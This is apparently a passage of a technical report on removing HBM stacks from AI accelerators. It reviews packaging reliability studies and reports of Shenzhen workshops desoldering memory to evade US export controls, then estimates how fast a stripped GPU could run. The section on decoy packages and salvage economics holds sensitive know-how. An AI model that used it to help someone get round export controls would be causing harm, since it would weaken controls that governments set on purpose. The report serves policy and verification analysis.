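Yip and colleagues measured bending in an 85 mm CoWoS package with two silicon interposers, each carrying a processor and four HBM stacks. The package bowed by 198 µm at room temperature and by 153 µm in the opposite direction at 250 °C, so its center moved about 350 µm relative to its edges as it warmed. Clamping such a package flat before heating it would resist that movement and put part of the load on the joints.

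A second version of the package had blocks of plain silicon in place of two of the four stacks on each interposer. It bowed 27% more than the four-stack version at room temperature and 13% more at 250 °C. After 200 cycles between −40 and 125 °C, the underfill beneath its interposers had cracked at the corners, and according to the paper, such cracks can continue into the substrate. The four-stack version passed 1,000 cycles.

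This result suggests that a stripped chip might run at first but fail early, because what occupies the memory sites affects the stress elsewhere in the package. However, an empty site is softer than a block of silicon and may behave differently. The problem was also marginal, since the cracks appeared mainly in units with unusually short bumps, and the design passed once the team made the bumps taller and thinned the interposer from 100 to 50 µm.

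Lee and colleagues tested 30 larger packages with 12 HBM3 stacks each. All 30 were sound after 700 cycles. After 1,000 cycles, 27 had cracks in the underfill at the points where three chips meet. The packages still passed the electrical test because the cracks had not reached the microbumps. A technician removing a stack would have to cut resin at these points, next to the logic die.

| Study | Package | Temperature cycles | Result |
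|---|---|---|---|
| Yip and colleagues | Silicon interposers, 4 HBM stacks on each | 1,000 at −40 to 125 °C | Passed |
| Yip and colleagues | Same, with 2 stacks on each replaced by plain silicon | 200 at −40 to 125 °C | Underfill cracked at interposer corners |
| Lee and colleagues | Silicon interposer, 12 HBM3 stacks | 1,000 at −40 to 125 °C | Underfill cracked in 27 of 30; electrical test passed |
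| *Module Stress Reduction for 2.5D TSV Based Heterogeneous Package* | Silicon interposer, 2 imitation HBM stacks | −65 to 125 °C; number not given | Underfill cracked at the logic die's corner |
| Hu and colleagues | CoWoS-L, 8 HBM stacks | 1,500 at −40 to 125 °C | No significant change in resistance |

The crack in *Module Stress Reduction* formed between the top die and the interposer, so the upper joints can fail even though they connect silicon to silicon. The packaging company Amkor fixed the problem with a different underfill and a softer lid adhesive, but the new package warped more. The CoWoS-L result applies most directly to recent chips, since the B200 and B300 use that type of package. Hu and colleagues credit the molded interposer with absorbing some of the mismatch between the dies and the substrate.

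Each cycle from −40 to 125 °C covers 165 K, not much less than the temperature rise needed to melt the solder. Packages survive hundreds of these cycles, and the TSMC packages described earlier survived six reflows. Heating a package once, slowly and evenly, would therefore probably do little harm. If removal ruins the package, force and uneven heating are the more likely causes.

The thermal cycling results may not predict damage during memory removal. The cycles peak at 125 °C, about 90 K below the solder's melting point, and resin softens and expands faster above its glass transition temperature. Several of the test packages also contained dummy chips that could only be used to check whether connections were intact, so the results cannot show that a working processor would keep all its functions.

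Moisture can also damage chips that have spent years in a data center. Resin absorbs water from the air, and fast heating turns the water to steam, which can push layers apart. To prevent this, technicians usually bake a part gently before soldering it.

### Cracks inside the logic die

The weakest part of the logic die faces the interposer. A processor has more than ten layers of copper wiring with insulation between them, and because the die sits face down, these layers are just above the microbumps. Manufacturers use "low-k" insulators because they let signals travel faster, but *3-D Fracture Study Of The BEoL Cu/Low-k Stack* describes them as softer, easier to crack and worse at sticking to metal than the silicon dioxide they replaced. A crack in these layers can cut the processor's circuits and can't be repaired.

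A crack grows if it would release more energy than it takes to split the material. Splitting a low-k interface typically takes 4 to 5 joules per square meter (J/m²). Zhang and colleagues calculated the energy released for a small chip, 8 by 7 mm, soldered directly to an organic substrate. In a bare chip, it was at most about 1 J/m². In a package with underfill, simulated between −55 and 125 °C, it reached 16 J/m² for the softest insulator. The energy was generally even higher when the chip cooled from soldering temperature before the underfill was in place. An insulator three times as stiff reduced the energy to about a third.

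Factories have seen this damage. *Parametric Study of Low-k Layer Stress for a Flip-Chip Chip Size Package* reports a defect called a "white bump" after soldering, with the highest stress where the low-k layer meets the chip's metal pad. *Chip Package Interaction Understanding of Contributing Factors in Back End of Line* reports that copper pillars, which microbumps also use, make the problem worse. In a Chip Scale Review (2020) comparison of ways to solder a new chip to a substrate, heating the whole assembly in an oven produced clear cracks in the low-k layer, while heating with a laser produced no visible cracks. This favors local heating for removal too, although the experiment concerned assembly.

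The logic die in a CoWoS-S package is better protected than the chips in these studies, because it sits on silicon and its underfill has already cured. Removal could weaken that protection if a chemical softened the underfill beneath the logic die, bringing the die's joints closer to the condition that Zhang and colleagues found worst. The technician would also have to cool the package while the underfill was still weak.

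Pulling on the stack is probably more dangerous to the logic die than heat. Resin fills the gap between them, so lifting the stack before cutting the resin also pulls up on the edge of the die. Zhang and colleagues found that low-k cracks start near the outermost bumps and open mostly by peeling apart, and such a pull would load them in the same way. Cutting a trench in the resin between the stack and the die would remove most of this force. The danger is greater with EMIB, where the logic die has no silicon interposer beneath it and starts out under more strain.

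### Torn pads and a cracked interposer

When a stack is forced off, the break follows the weakest path. If the solder has melted and the resin is no longer bonded to the surface, the joints separate cleanly. If the resin is still bonded, the break may run below the pads and tear them off along with some of the wiring underneath.

Torn pads matter most to anyone attaching new memory. Lee and colleagues give 7,000 to 8,000 bumps for an HBM3 stack, so 1% of the pads is 70 to 80. The spare connections in the HBM standard could cover a few scattered losses, but resin tends to tear out pads in patches, and one patch could include more connections than a channel has spares. A processor that will run without the stack does not need these pads, but it can still fail if the tear goes deep enough to break power wiring shared with other parts of the package or to connect power to ground.

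A fractured interposer is more serious because a crack beneath the logic die can cut the die's connections to the substrate. The silicon is only about 100 µm thick. Tom's Hardware's *Is AMD Vega's Package Construction A Problem?* describes the interposer in Vega, an older graphics card with HBM, as extremely thin and fragile, and says this is probably why AMD warned its partners to take care when cleaning off thermal paste. That package had deep gaps between the processor and the memory with no resin in them, and a stripped accelerator would have a similar exposed area.

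Removing the stack also takes away a stiff block about 0.7 mm thick. The stiffness of a plate rises with the cube of its thickness, so if the stack counted as solid silicon, the two together would be several hundred times stiffer than the interposer alone. The substrate and the resin below still support the interposer against bending, but they protect it less against a blade or a cutter pressing on one spot. A crack could easily start at the edges of the site, where thick material meets thin, and one of those edges is right beside the logic die.

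In simulations by Yip and colleagues, thinning the interposer from 100 to 50 µm lowered the stress at its corners by 20%, because thinner silicon resists the substrate's movement less. The bare site may therefore tolerate temperature changes fairly well as long as no tool damages it. After removing the memory, a technician could glue a blank filler into the gap so that the cooler presses evenly across the package. The MediaTek test with silicon blocks suggests that a filler can raise the stress elsewhere, so it would make sense to try one on a few units first.

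### Stray solder

Molten solder can bridge neighboring pads. On the original HBM grid, bumps about 25 µm across are spaced 55 µm center to center, leaving gaps of about 30 µm. Lifting a stack at an angle or dragging it sideways could smear solder across that gap. Cloutier and colleagues saw a mild form of this with larger joints. Tilted loads cracked some joints at room temperature, while at 120 °C the solder spread and narrowed the space between neighbors. Their joints were 186 µm apart, so the solder had much farther to spread before it could form a bridge.

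A solder bridge between two signal pads may do no harm once the memory is gone, especially if the processor has turned off the circuits for that site. A bridge between power and ground could stop the chip from starting or burn out part of the package. A technician might be able to repair such a fault by removing the excess solder, because the pads are exposed.

Solder bridges under the logic die would be out of reach. Intact underfill prevents them by surrounding each joint with resin, but if the underfill has separated from the die, solder that melts during removal can seep into the crack and join two bumps. Acoustic microscopes, which use sound waves to find gaps inside a package, can detect this separation without cutting the package open. An inspector could scan each chip before heating it and set aside any that are already cracked.

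### Heat reaching the neighbors

The gaps between chips in the Samsung package are 60 µm wide, about the thickness of a hair. The silicon interposer runs beneath the chips on both sides of each gap and conducts heat far better than resin does. If a technician heats a stack to 220 °C for more than a moment, the near edge of the logic die will also become hot.

The logic die can probably withstand this heat. Zhang and colleagues note that making a chip's wiring involves temperatures of up to 400 °C, and the finished die goes through several rounds of soldering. The package also tolerates long exposure to moderate heat. Test units passed 1,000 hours at 150 °C in the MediaTek study and 1,500 hours in the CoWoS-L study. Local heating strains the silicon, but only slightly over such short distances. If a stack is 150 K hotter than the material around it, its edge moves outward by about 2 µm. The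 resin may absorb that movement, although a very steep change in temperature could crack a brittle layer.

A neighboring memory stack is more vulnerable because it consists of many thin dies and small solder joints. Excessive or rapid heating reportedly causes the cracks and warping in the salvage workshops (TechRadar, *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*, 2026). A stack has to survive ordinary soldering during manufacturing, so a brief rise to that temperature should be safe, but repeating it each time a neighbor is removed is riskier. This risk matters only if an agreement lets the owner keep some of the memory, because otherwise the technician has only the logic die and the package to protect.

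### Likely results for each method

A modest trial could replace much of this reasoning with data. It would involve removing the memory from a few dozen surplus accelerators, scanning them for cracks, running them under load and then cycling their temperature. The table below instead gives engineering judgments based on the tests above. These judgments apply only if the processor's software and circuits allow it to run with memory missing.

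| Method | Logic die intact | Processor runs | Site can take new memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milling into the base die and leaving the joints | Very likely | Likely | No, unless someone clears the rest |
| Milling down to the joints | Likely | Uncertain | Possible after cleaning |
| Milling, then plasma etching from above | Likely | Uncertain | Possible; probably the best chance |
| Heating one stack and lifting it | Likely | Uncertain | Unlikely unless the underfill has softened |
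| Heating the whole package and prying | Uncertain | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Softening the resin with chemicals | Uncertain | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Sawing out the stack with its part of the interposer | Likely | Unlikely | No |

Milling into the base die ranks first because it avoids most of the damage described above. The solder stays solid, nothing pulls on the logic die, and the bottom of the stack still covers the interposer. The main remaining risks are vibration, debris and smeared metal. Milling deeper removes the silicon that protects the interposer, and Hunt and colleagues note that mold compound is difficult to clear without damaging the metal on top of the interposer.

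Local heating should also spare the logic die if the technician first cuts the resin between the die and the stack. It is harder to judge whether the processor would still run, because that depends on how the underfill separates, and no one has published a measurement of this for an HBM stack. Prying at a hot package bends and peels it while the solder is molten. Chemicals would probably weaken the resin that supports the processor as well.

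Sawing is the clearest example of how removing the memory can ruin the package but leave the logic die working. If the cut misses the logic die, its circuits can survive even though the interposer and substrate lose part of their wiring. To use the processor again, someone would have to free the die from its underfill without cracking the low-k layers and then mount it in a new package, which is harder than removing a memory stack that doesn't need to survive.

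## Reports of memory salvaged from packaged chips

The only reports of people regularly removing HBM from packaged chips concern efforts to evade US export controls. American rules restrict the sale of loose HBM stacks to China but treat a stack inside a finished chip differently. Traders therefore have a reason to attach memory to a cheap processor, ship the package and then remove the memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis alleged such a trade in April 2025, and the technology news site The Information described another in November 2026. If these accounts are right, technicians have separated HBM from processors many times, which is hard to reconcile with how firmly underfill holds a stack in an ordinary accelerator.

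### The US rule on packaged memory

The restriction dates from a 2024 rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, titled *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The rule took effect on December 2, 2024, and exporters had until December 31 to comply with its section on HBM.

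The rule covers HBM whose "memory bandwidth density", the bandwidth of the stack divided by its area, is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. An HBM3E stack that supplies 1.2 TB/s and measures about 11 by 11 mm has a density of about 10. The bureau noted that every stack then in production was over the limit. It chose density instead of plain bandwidth so that chipmakers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. An exporter needs a license to send such memory to China, and the bureau's default is to refuse one if the recipient is a Chinese company.

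A technical note excludes from the rule chips that combine HBM and logic in one package, if "the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing." The rule still covers HBM permanently attached to a logic chip that serves only as its control interface.

Officials judge an excluded chip by its computing power instead. They multiply its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that scores below 1,600, which is equivalent to 100 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, falls outside both of the rule's categories for advanced processors, regardless of how much memory it carries.

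The bureau wrote that it was concerned about memory exported on its own, and that once a stack is part of a larger product, the controls on that product are sufficient. This reasoning works only if the memory stays in the package, or if removing it costs more than the memory is worth. The bureau was more careful about loose memory. It lets US and allied companies send some less advanced HBM to packaging plants in China that such companies own and operate, but they must track the stacks that go out and come back, and resolve or report any discrepancy.

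A package designed to carry memory past the controls is unlikely to qualify for the exclusion. TechRadar argues that processing can hardly be the dominant function of a product whose value lies almost entirely in its memory. This legal question does not affect whether the memory can be physically removed.

### The Faraday allegation

The 2025 allegation comes from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025). They wrote that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, was supplying HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for other firms. Faraday allegedly had SPIL, a packaging company, mount the memory beside a cheap logic die made with an older 16-nanometer process, then shipped the packages to China. According to the article, companies there could recover the memory by desoldering it.

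The authors guessed that the memory could be removed because the packages were designed to come apart easily, perhaps with "very weak low-temperature solder bumps." To support the wider allegation, they cited a steep rise in CoAsia's revenue just after the export controls took effect. Higher sales are consistent with the allegation, but they do not show where the stacks ended up or whether anyone removed them from a package.

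Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* states as fact that the stacks were desoldered and that Huawei reinstalled them on its Ascend 910C processors. If so, at least some of the memory still worked. According to TechRadar, teardowns have found Samsung and SK Hynix memory in the 910C. This is weak evidence of salvage because Huawei had stockpiled loose stacks before the ban, so the memory may never have been in another package.

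Faraday denied breaching export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. TechRadar quotes its president, Steve Wang, as telling the Taipei Times, "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering." Wang's statement contradicts SemiAnalysis, but the denial of a breach does not, because SemiAnalysis had called the shipments technically allowed.

Wang is probably close to right about ordinary packages, because the cured underfill would still hold the stack after the solder melted. For Faraday's packages, simple desoldering would rarely have produced a working stack if SPIL used standard solder and underfill, but it could have worked well if SPIL used weak solder and no underfill. No public teardown of one of these packages appears to exist, and Faraday had an obvious interest in saying that recovery was impossible.

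The trade seemed to fade after that. TechRadar reports that SemiAnalysis believed by September 2025 that the flow through CoAsia and Faraday had stopped, and that AI Frontiers described the problem in February 2026 as apparently contained.

### The Shenzhen workshops

In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a similar technique that had begun to spread among smugglers. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia reportedly bond Samsung and SK Hynix stacks to processors too weak for any data center, and the packages reach mainland China through Hong Kong as ordinary processors. Workshops in Shenzhen then take the packages apart.

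The memory in this case is HBM3E, the type used in NVIDIA's B200. According to Stan, a broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei has also reportedly told some customers to find their own HBM for its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT.

Accounts differ on how often the stacks break. Stan says many do, and TechRadar cites the Seoul Economic Daily as reporting high failure rates. *韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지* (서, 2026) and *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장* (한, 2026), from two other Korean newspapers, describe breakage only as a risk of careless heating. None of these articles gives a failure rate. All seem to rely on The Information's article, so any agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

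The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and other people familiar with Huawei's supply chain. The smugglers and brokers are anonymous, and some of them profit from the trade they describe. TechRadar points out that the report included no shipment volumes, seizures or company names, and The Information said the full extent of the smuggling was unclear.

Samsung and SK Hynix said they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix added that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Even if true, these statements don't cast doubt on the reports of the workshops, because a memory maker can sell legally to a chip design firm abroad without knowing what happens to the stacks afterwards.

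Some workshops probably recover working stacks. The sources describe a simple process and admit that it often goes wrong, which people inventing a story would have little reason to do. Buyers also have a strong incentive to check what they are getting, because an accelerator needs six to eight stacks, which would cost $24,000 to $32,000 at the reported price. But nobody has published a test of a salvaged stack, and the number recovered could be anywhere from a few hundred to many thousands.

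The price also makes it hard to infer how skilled the workshops are. A trader breaks even when

share of stacks that survive × selling price = cost of each stack delivered to the workshop.

Suppose the memory, the decoy processor, the packaging and the transport together cost $1,000 per stack. At a selling price of $4,000, the trader breaks even if one stack in four survives. At $500, the trader would lose money even if every stack survived. When memory prices are high, the trade can therefore be profitable even if most stacks are destroyed. The trader may need a higher survival rate than this calculation suggests, because the broker was quoting a price for HBM3E in general and a salvaged stack might sell for less.

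### How far this applies to an ordinary accelerator

The workshops want only the memory, so they can use methods that an inspector who has to return a working processor cannot. They can heat the whole package, pry against the logic die and bend the interposer. They could even grind away the substrate and interposer from below, leaving the stack until last.

The reports therefore do not show whether the processor survives. Each broken stack costs a workshop up to $4,000 in lost sales, but does not count against an agreement.

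The decoy packages may also be much easier to take apart than a real accelerator.

| | Decoy package | Data-center accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Solder under the stack | Unknown; possibly a weak type with a low melting point | Usually lead-free solder that melts at around 220 °C |
| Underfill | Unknown; possibly weak or absent | Hardened epoxy |
| What the package must withstand | A journey to a workshop | Further soldering, then years of heating and cooling |
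| Part to be saved | Memory | Processor |
| Part that can be sacrificed | Processor and interposer | Memory |

A decoy only has to survive shipping, so its maker could leave out the underfill that an accelerator needs. The maker could also attach the memory stack with a low-melting solder such as tin-bismuth, which melts at about 138 °C. A technician could then melt the joints under the stack while keeping the joints inside it about 80 °C below their melting point.

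The reported breakage is a reason to doubt that the stacks in the 2026 packages are held only by low-temperature solder. Stacks attached that way should come off with gentle heat, and fewer of them should crack. Careless heating could explain the damage, but so could ordinary solder or underfill. The packaging firms may not know what the packages are for, in which case they would probably use their standard process, which includes resin.

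The lessons for an accelerator depend on whether the packages the workshops open contain hardened underfill. If the packages do not, the job is much the same as that of the IBM technicians who replaced chips on ceramic modules, and the workshops' success is almost no evidence about whether a glued-down stack can be removed. Packages without hardened underfill seem likelier, because the reports describe a method that relies on melting solder, and a trader who plans to remove the memory has good reason to ask for a package that allows it.

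If the packages do contain ordinary underfill, the reports would mean that heat and force can sometimes free a stack from cured epoxy with the memory still working, which no published study has shown. Removing a stack that doesn't need to survive should be easier, so heating one stack and lifting it off would look like a more realistic option for an inspector. The risk to the interposer and the logic die would still be unknown.

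A laboratory could probably settle the question with a single unopened decoy, by cutting a cross-section to check for resin under the stack and testing a small sample of solder to find its melting point. The discarded processors are the nearest known thing to a batch of stripped chips. Powering up a few dozen would give a first estimate of how many survive rough handling, although these small, cheap dies are a poor substitute for the large ones in an accelerator.

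The reports also don't show that anyone can restore a stripped accelerator. Huawei's customers want memory for new chips, so an assembly plant would place the salvaged stacks on new interposers with clean pads. Restoring a stripped accelerator would mean attaching memory to a used interposer, next to a processor already in place.

The trade gives inspectors a reason to destroy the memory as they remove it. At $4,000 a stack, the eight stacks from one B200 would be worth about $32,000, and those from 10,000 B200s about $320 million. Anyone who removed them intact would have to guard 80,000 small parts that smugglers already know how to sell, whereas milling the stacks away would leave no memory to guard.

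## What a chip can do without some or all of its memory

If the logic die survives the removal of its memory, its usefulness depends on whether it will start and how fast it can get data from elsewhere. Nobody appears to have published a test of switching on a stripped chip, so whether it starts has to be inferred from how NVIDIA's chips boot. The loss of speed is easier to estimate because it can be calculated with simple arithmetic, and engineers have measured intact chips running from slower memory.

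### Whether the chip starts

NVIDIA's accelerators, called GPUs, must complete a fixed start-up sequence before they can run programs. The Linux kernel documentation's *Device Initialization (devinit)* describes the sequence for Ampere, the generation before the H100. A built-in script sets the timings of the memory controllers, along with power, clocks and cooling, and most of the GPU is unusable until it finishes. Firmware then clears the memory to prepare its error correction, according to *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* in the same documentation. If the memory is missing, either step could fail and halt start-up.

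The H100 and the B200 use a different boot process. According to *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* in the Linux kernel documentation, a small security processor runs code fixed in the chip and checks a cryptographic signature on the next piece of firmware, which then loads the main firmware. The message that starts this process gives the position and size of a region in the GPU's memory. In the Linux kernel source code, the driver works down from the top of that memory, reserving 1 MB for the region, then space for a boot loader, the main firmware and the firmware's working data.

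A chip with no HBM has nowhere to store any of this. The owner could rewrite the Linux driver, which is public, but could not change the signed firmware without NVIDIA's signing key. A fully stripped H100 therefore probably won't start with its current firmware.

NVIDIA could probably solve this if it wanted to, because it knows how to write firmware for a GPU without dedicated memory. The GPU in its DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, shares ordinary memory with the CPU. NVIDIA's *DGX Spark / GB10 FAQ* explains that the usual tool for checking GPU memory reports "Not Supported" because the GPU has no memory of its own. However, NVIDIA designed that chip to work this way, unlike the H100.

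A chip that keeps some of its stacks is more likely to work than one that keeps none. The H100 already runs with one of its six memory sites idle. The GH200, which joins the same type of processor to an NVIDIA CPU, seems to use all six, since its 96 GB of HBM matches six stacks of 16 GB.

An owner probably can't change the number of stacks in use after the chip leaves the factory. The security processor has an interface for changing settings without new firmware, but the examples in the Linux documentation are features such as error correction and NVLink, not memory sites. Software also can't easily avoid missing memory. *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (2026) describes an H100 cache with 80 banks and a hash function that scatters addresses among them. If the memory behind some banks were missing, the gaps would probably be spread throughout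 the address range.

GPU failures in normal use also hint that a GPU cannot drop a dead stack and carry on with the rest. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) report in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that HBM faults are the leading cause of GPU failures in data centers. If a GPU could run on its remaining stacks, fewer of these faults would disable it entirely. This is weak evidence, since many HBM faults may not be confined to one stack. Still, negotiators who want partly stripped chips to keep working should plan on needing NVIDIA's help. The rest of this section assumes that the chip starts.

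### What the processor can still reach

The logic die has some memory of its own. In the H100, 132 compute units share a 50 MB cache, called L2, and each unit has another 256 KB, or about 33 MB in total. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the speed of this on-chip memory as roughly 80 TB/s, more than 20 times that of the H100's HBM. But even a small language model, with 7 billion parameters, takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which is 280 times the size of the L2 cache.

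The cache may also shrink when memory is removed. NVIDIA gives the full six-stack design 60 MB of L2, but the H100 has 50 MB, seemingly because one of its memory sites is idle. NVIDIA also lets customers divide one GPU into several smaller ones. A table in *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) shows that the smallest partition of a GH200 gets an eighth of the memory and L2 and about an eighth of the bandwidth. If L2 also shrinks in proportion to memory on chips with stacks removed, an H100 with one stack would have 10 MB of L2.

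The next source of data is host memory, the ordinary memory attached to the server's CPU. It holds terabytes, but the H100 reaches it over PCIe at only 64 GB/s in each direction. The GH200 has a faster link, NVLink-C2C, rated at 450 GB/s each way. *Pie* (2024) reports measured rates of 419 GB/s toward the GPU and 371 GB/s back.

The host memory itself can be a bottleneck. Yuan and colleagues put its bandwidth at about 200 GB/s in an H200 server. Eight stripped chips drawing on it at once would get 25 GB/s each, well below the 64 GB/s that each chip's PCIe link can carry. The PCIe figures below assume that a chip gets the full 64 GB/s, so they are generous.

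A stripped chip could also use the memory of neighboring chips. NVLink, the connection between NVIDIA GPUs, carries up to 450 GB/s each way on an H100. NVIDIA's largest racks connect 72 GPUs by NVLink. *Harvest* (2026) describes software that uses spare HBM on a neighboring GPU as a cache, because fetching data from there is faster than fetching it from host memory over PCIe. To prevent this, an inspector would need to strip every chip in a server or rack, or move the stripped chips away from the intact ones.

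### The roofline rule

A processor can compute only as fast as its data arrive. How much this matters depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the processor performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The roofline rule combines the two limits:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak compute speed) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

*Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems* (Khalilov, Fusco and colleagues, 2024) lists the H100's advertised speed on 16-bit numbers as 989 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second). Dividing this by the chip's memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s gives 295 operations per byte. A task that performs more operations than this for each byte it moves to or from memory can in principle use the whole processor. Below that threshold, reducing the bandwidth slows the task proportionally.

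The table applies the rule to an H100 with all its stacks, with one, and with none. The last column gives the time to read a 14 GB model once, which is roughly how long the chip takes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) for a single user.

| Memory available | Bandwidth | Operations per byte needed for full speed | Time to read a 14 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stacks | 3,350 GB/s | 295 | 4 ms |
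| One stack | 670 GB/s | 1,480 | 21 ms |
| No stacks, NVLink-C2C to host memory | 450 GB/s | 2,200 | 31 ms |
| No stacks, PCIe to host memory | 64 GB/s | 15,450 | 219 ms |

The third row applies to the GH200, since an ordinary H100 has no NVLink-C2C. One remaining stack gives about ten times the bandwidth of PCIe, so going from one stack to none cuts bandwidth by a larger factor than going from five to one.

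### Large matrix products

Training a model and having it read a user's prompt both consist mostly of multiplying large matrices. These multiplications can avoid part of the slowdown from losing memory, because the processor can use each number many times after fetching it.

Suppose the processor works on a square tile of the output, T numbers wide, and keeps the running totals in its cache. At each step it fetches T numbers from each of the two input matrices. At 2 bytes per number, that is 4T bytes. It multiplies every number from one set by every number from the other and adds the results to the totals, which takes 2T² operations. The arithmetic intensity is therefore

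2T² ÷ 4T = T/2 operations per byte.

A tile 3,500 numbers wide takes up 49 MB with 32-bit totals, which nearly fills the L2 cache. Its intensity is 1,750 operations per byte, enough for full speed with one stack and the whole cache. With no stacks, the processor could reach at most 112 TFLOP/s (11% of its peak) over PCIe and 788 TFLOP/s (80%) over NVLink-C2C.

Current software does far worse. Khalilov and colleagues multiplied 4 GB matrices of 16-bit numbers on a GH200. The GPU reached 612 TFLOP/s with everything in HBM, but 36.4 TFLOP/s, less than 4% of its advertised peak, with both inputs in host memory. This is the closest published measurement to a chip stripped of HBM, though it is somewhat favorable because the output stayed in HBM.

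The main reason is probably that the L2 cache does not store data from host memory. Khalilov and colleagues timed repeated reads and found that data from host memory stayed in the small caches of the individual compute units, but the L2 held only data from HBM, either the GPU's own or a neighbor's. Their timing test is better evidence on this point than *Taming GPU Underutilization*, which describes data read over NVLink-C2C as cached by the processor that reads it, without distinguishing the two levels of cache.

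Without the L2, each compute unit has to fetch its own inputs, and the tile can be no larger than one unit can hold. A common size is 128 by 256 numbers, which gives 85 operations per byte. Multiplying that by the 419 GB/s that *Pie* reports gives 36 TFLOP/s, almost exactly the measured speed. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the same software would reach only about 5 TFLOP/s over PCIe, less than a hundredth of what the intact GPU achieved.

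Better software could recover some of the lost throughput. On the H100, groups of compute units can read each other's memory directly. If 16 units fetched their inputs together and shared them, they could work on a tile four times as wide and four times as tall, with an intensity of about 340. This would give 22 TFLOP/s over PCIe and about 150 TFLOP/s over NVLink-C2C. Nobody seems to have tried this on a GPU without HBM.

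A chip that keeps one stack avoids most of this problem, because the L2 works normally for data in HBM. If it has only 10 MB of L2, the largest tile is about 1,580 numbers wide and the limit is 530 TFLOP/s. The real limit may be lower because, according to *Architecting the Next Generation*, the H100's L2 has two halves and keeps copies of some data in both, which reduces the useful space. In the worst case, with everything stored twice, the limit would be about 375 TFLOP/s, which is still 61% of the 612 TFLOP/s that Khalilov and colleagues measured with all the memory in place. Real programs would fall below these limits.

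One stack also lets programmers work around a slow link. *C2CServe* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a multiplication on a GH200 with the model's weights in host memory and the other data in HBM. NVIDIA's standard routines, which are designed for data held entirely in HBM, fetched the same 0.13 GB of weights about 40 times, moved 5.37 GB over the link and took 16.4 ms. A rewritten routine fetched the weights once and took 4.0 ms, which works out to about 340 TFLOP/s.

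The rewritten routine stores partial results in HBM, so it moved 5.18 GB to and from HBM instead of 1.23 GB. A single stack would need at least 7.7 ms to move that much data, still less than half the time of the standard routine. A chip with no HBM could not use this method.

### Decoding

Decoding, the stage in which a language model produces its output one token at a time, reuses almost none of the data it reads from memory. For each token, the GPU reads all the model's weights and the KV cache, a stored record of the conversation so far. For a single user, each 2-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is about 1 operation per byte. Most of the processor sits idle even with all five stacks. Patel and colleagues write that memory bandwidth limits most language-model inference (running a finished model).

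The time per token is therefore close to the model's size divided by the memory bandwidth. The 14 GB model produces about 240 tokens per second with five stacks, 48 with one, and fewer than 5 over PCIe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Programming and Optimizing Cache Coherent Heterogeneous Systems* (2024) supports this rule with measurements of a model stored largely in host memory, where a 2.81-fold difference in the speed of copying from that memory went with a 2.7-fold difference in inference speed.

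One stack of memory is enough to make an H100 useful. With one stack, it has two and a half times the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's DGX Spark, but 16 GB of capacity against the Spark's 128 GB. NVIDIA lists the Spark's bandwidth as 273 GB/s, which would give about 20 tokens per second on the same model.

Companies that serve many users get more out of each chip by decoding for them together. The GPU reads the weights once for the whole batch of conversations, so the intensity rises with the number of conversations. Each conversation also adds its own KV cache, which the GPU has to store and reread. In Llama 2 7B, an older open model of this size, the cache grows by about 0.5 MB per token, so a 1,000-token conversation takes up about 0.5 GB.

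This makes capacity as important as bandwidth. An intact H100 has 66 GB left after loading the model, enough for about 125 such conversations. It can read its full memory in 24 ms, so it produces up to 5,300 tokens per second across all users. A one-stack chip has 2 GB left, enough for three conversations, and produces about 130 tokens per second. Its total output falls by a factor of 40, while its bandwidth falls by a factor of only five.

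An owner with many chips can undo most of that extra loss by splitting the model across them. Five one-stack H100s have the same total memory and bandwidth as one intact H100. If each holds a fifth of the model, the group can decode about as fast as the intact chip, apart from the time spent passing results between chips. Removing four of every five stacks from a large fleet therefore cuts its decoding throughput by about four fifths, or somewhat more. Newer models with more compact KV caches also lose less on a single chip.

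With no HBM, a larger batch soon stops helping. Each conversation's KV cache takes 8 ms to cross the PCIe link, so the chip can produce at most about 120 tokens per second, however many users it serves. This limit is much less severe with NVLink-C2C. Luo and colleagues built a system that keeps weights in host memory and sends them to the GPU as needed, and it met its response-time targets in more than 95% of cases. The system still kept the KV cache in HBM, so the result is more relevant to chips with some HBM left than to chips with none.

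### How much memory training needs

Training takes far more memory than inference. For a common training method, Yuan and colleagues count at least 12 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and 8 for the optimizer state (running averages that control the size of each adjustment). Running the finished model takes only 2 bytes per parameter, plus the KV cache.

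By this count, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 84 GB for training, slightly more than an H100 has. A one-stack chip with 16 GB could hold the training state of a model with at most 1.3 billion parameters. Training also needs space for activations, the intermediate results that the chip saves to calculate the gradients.

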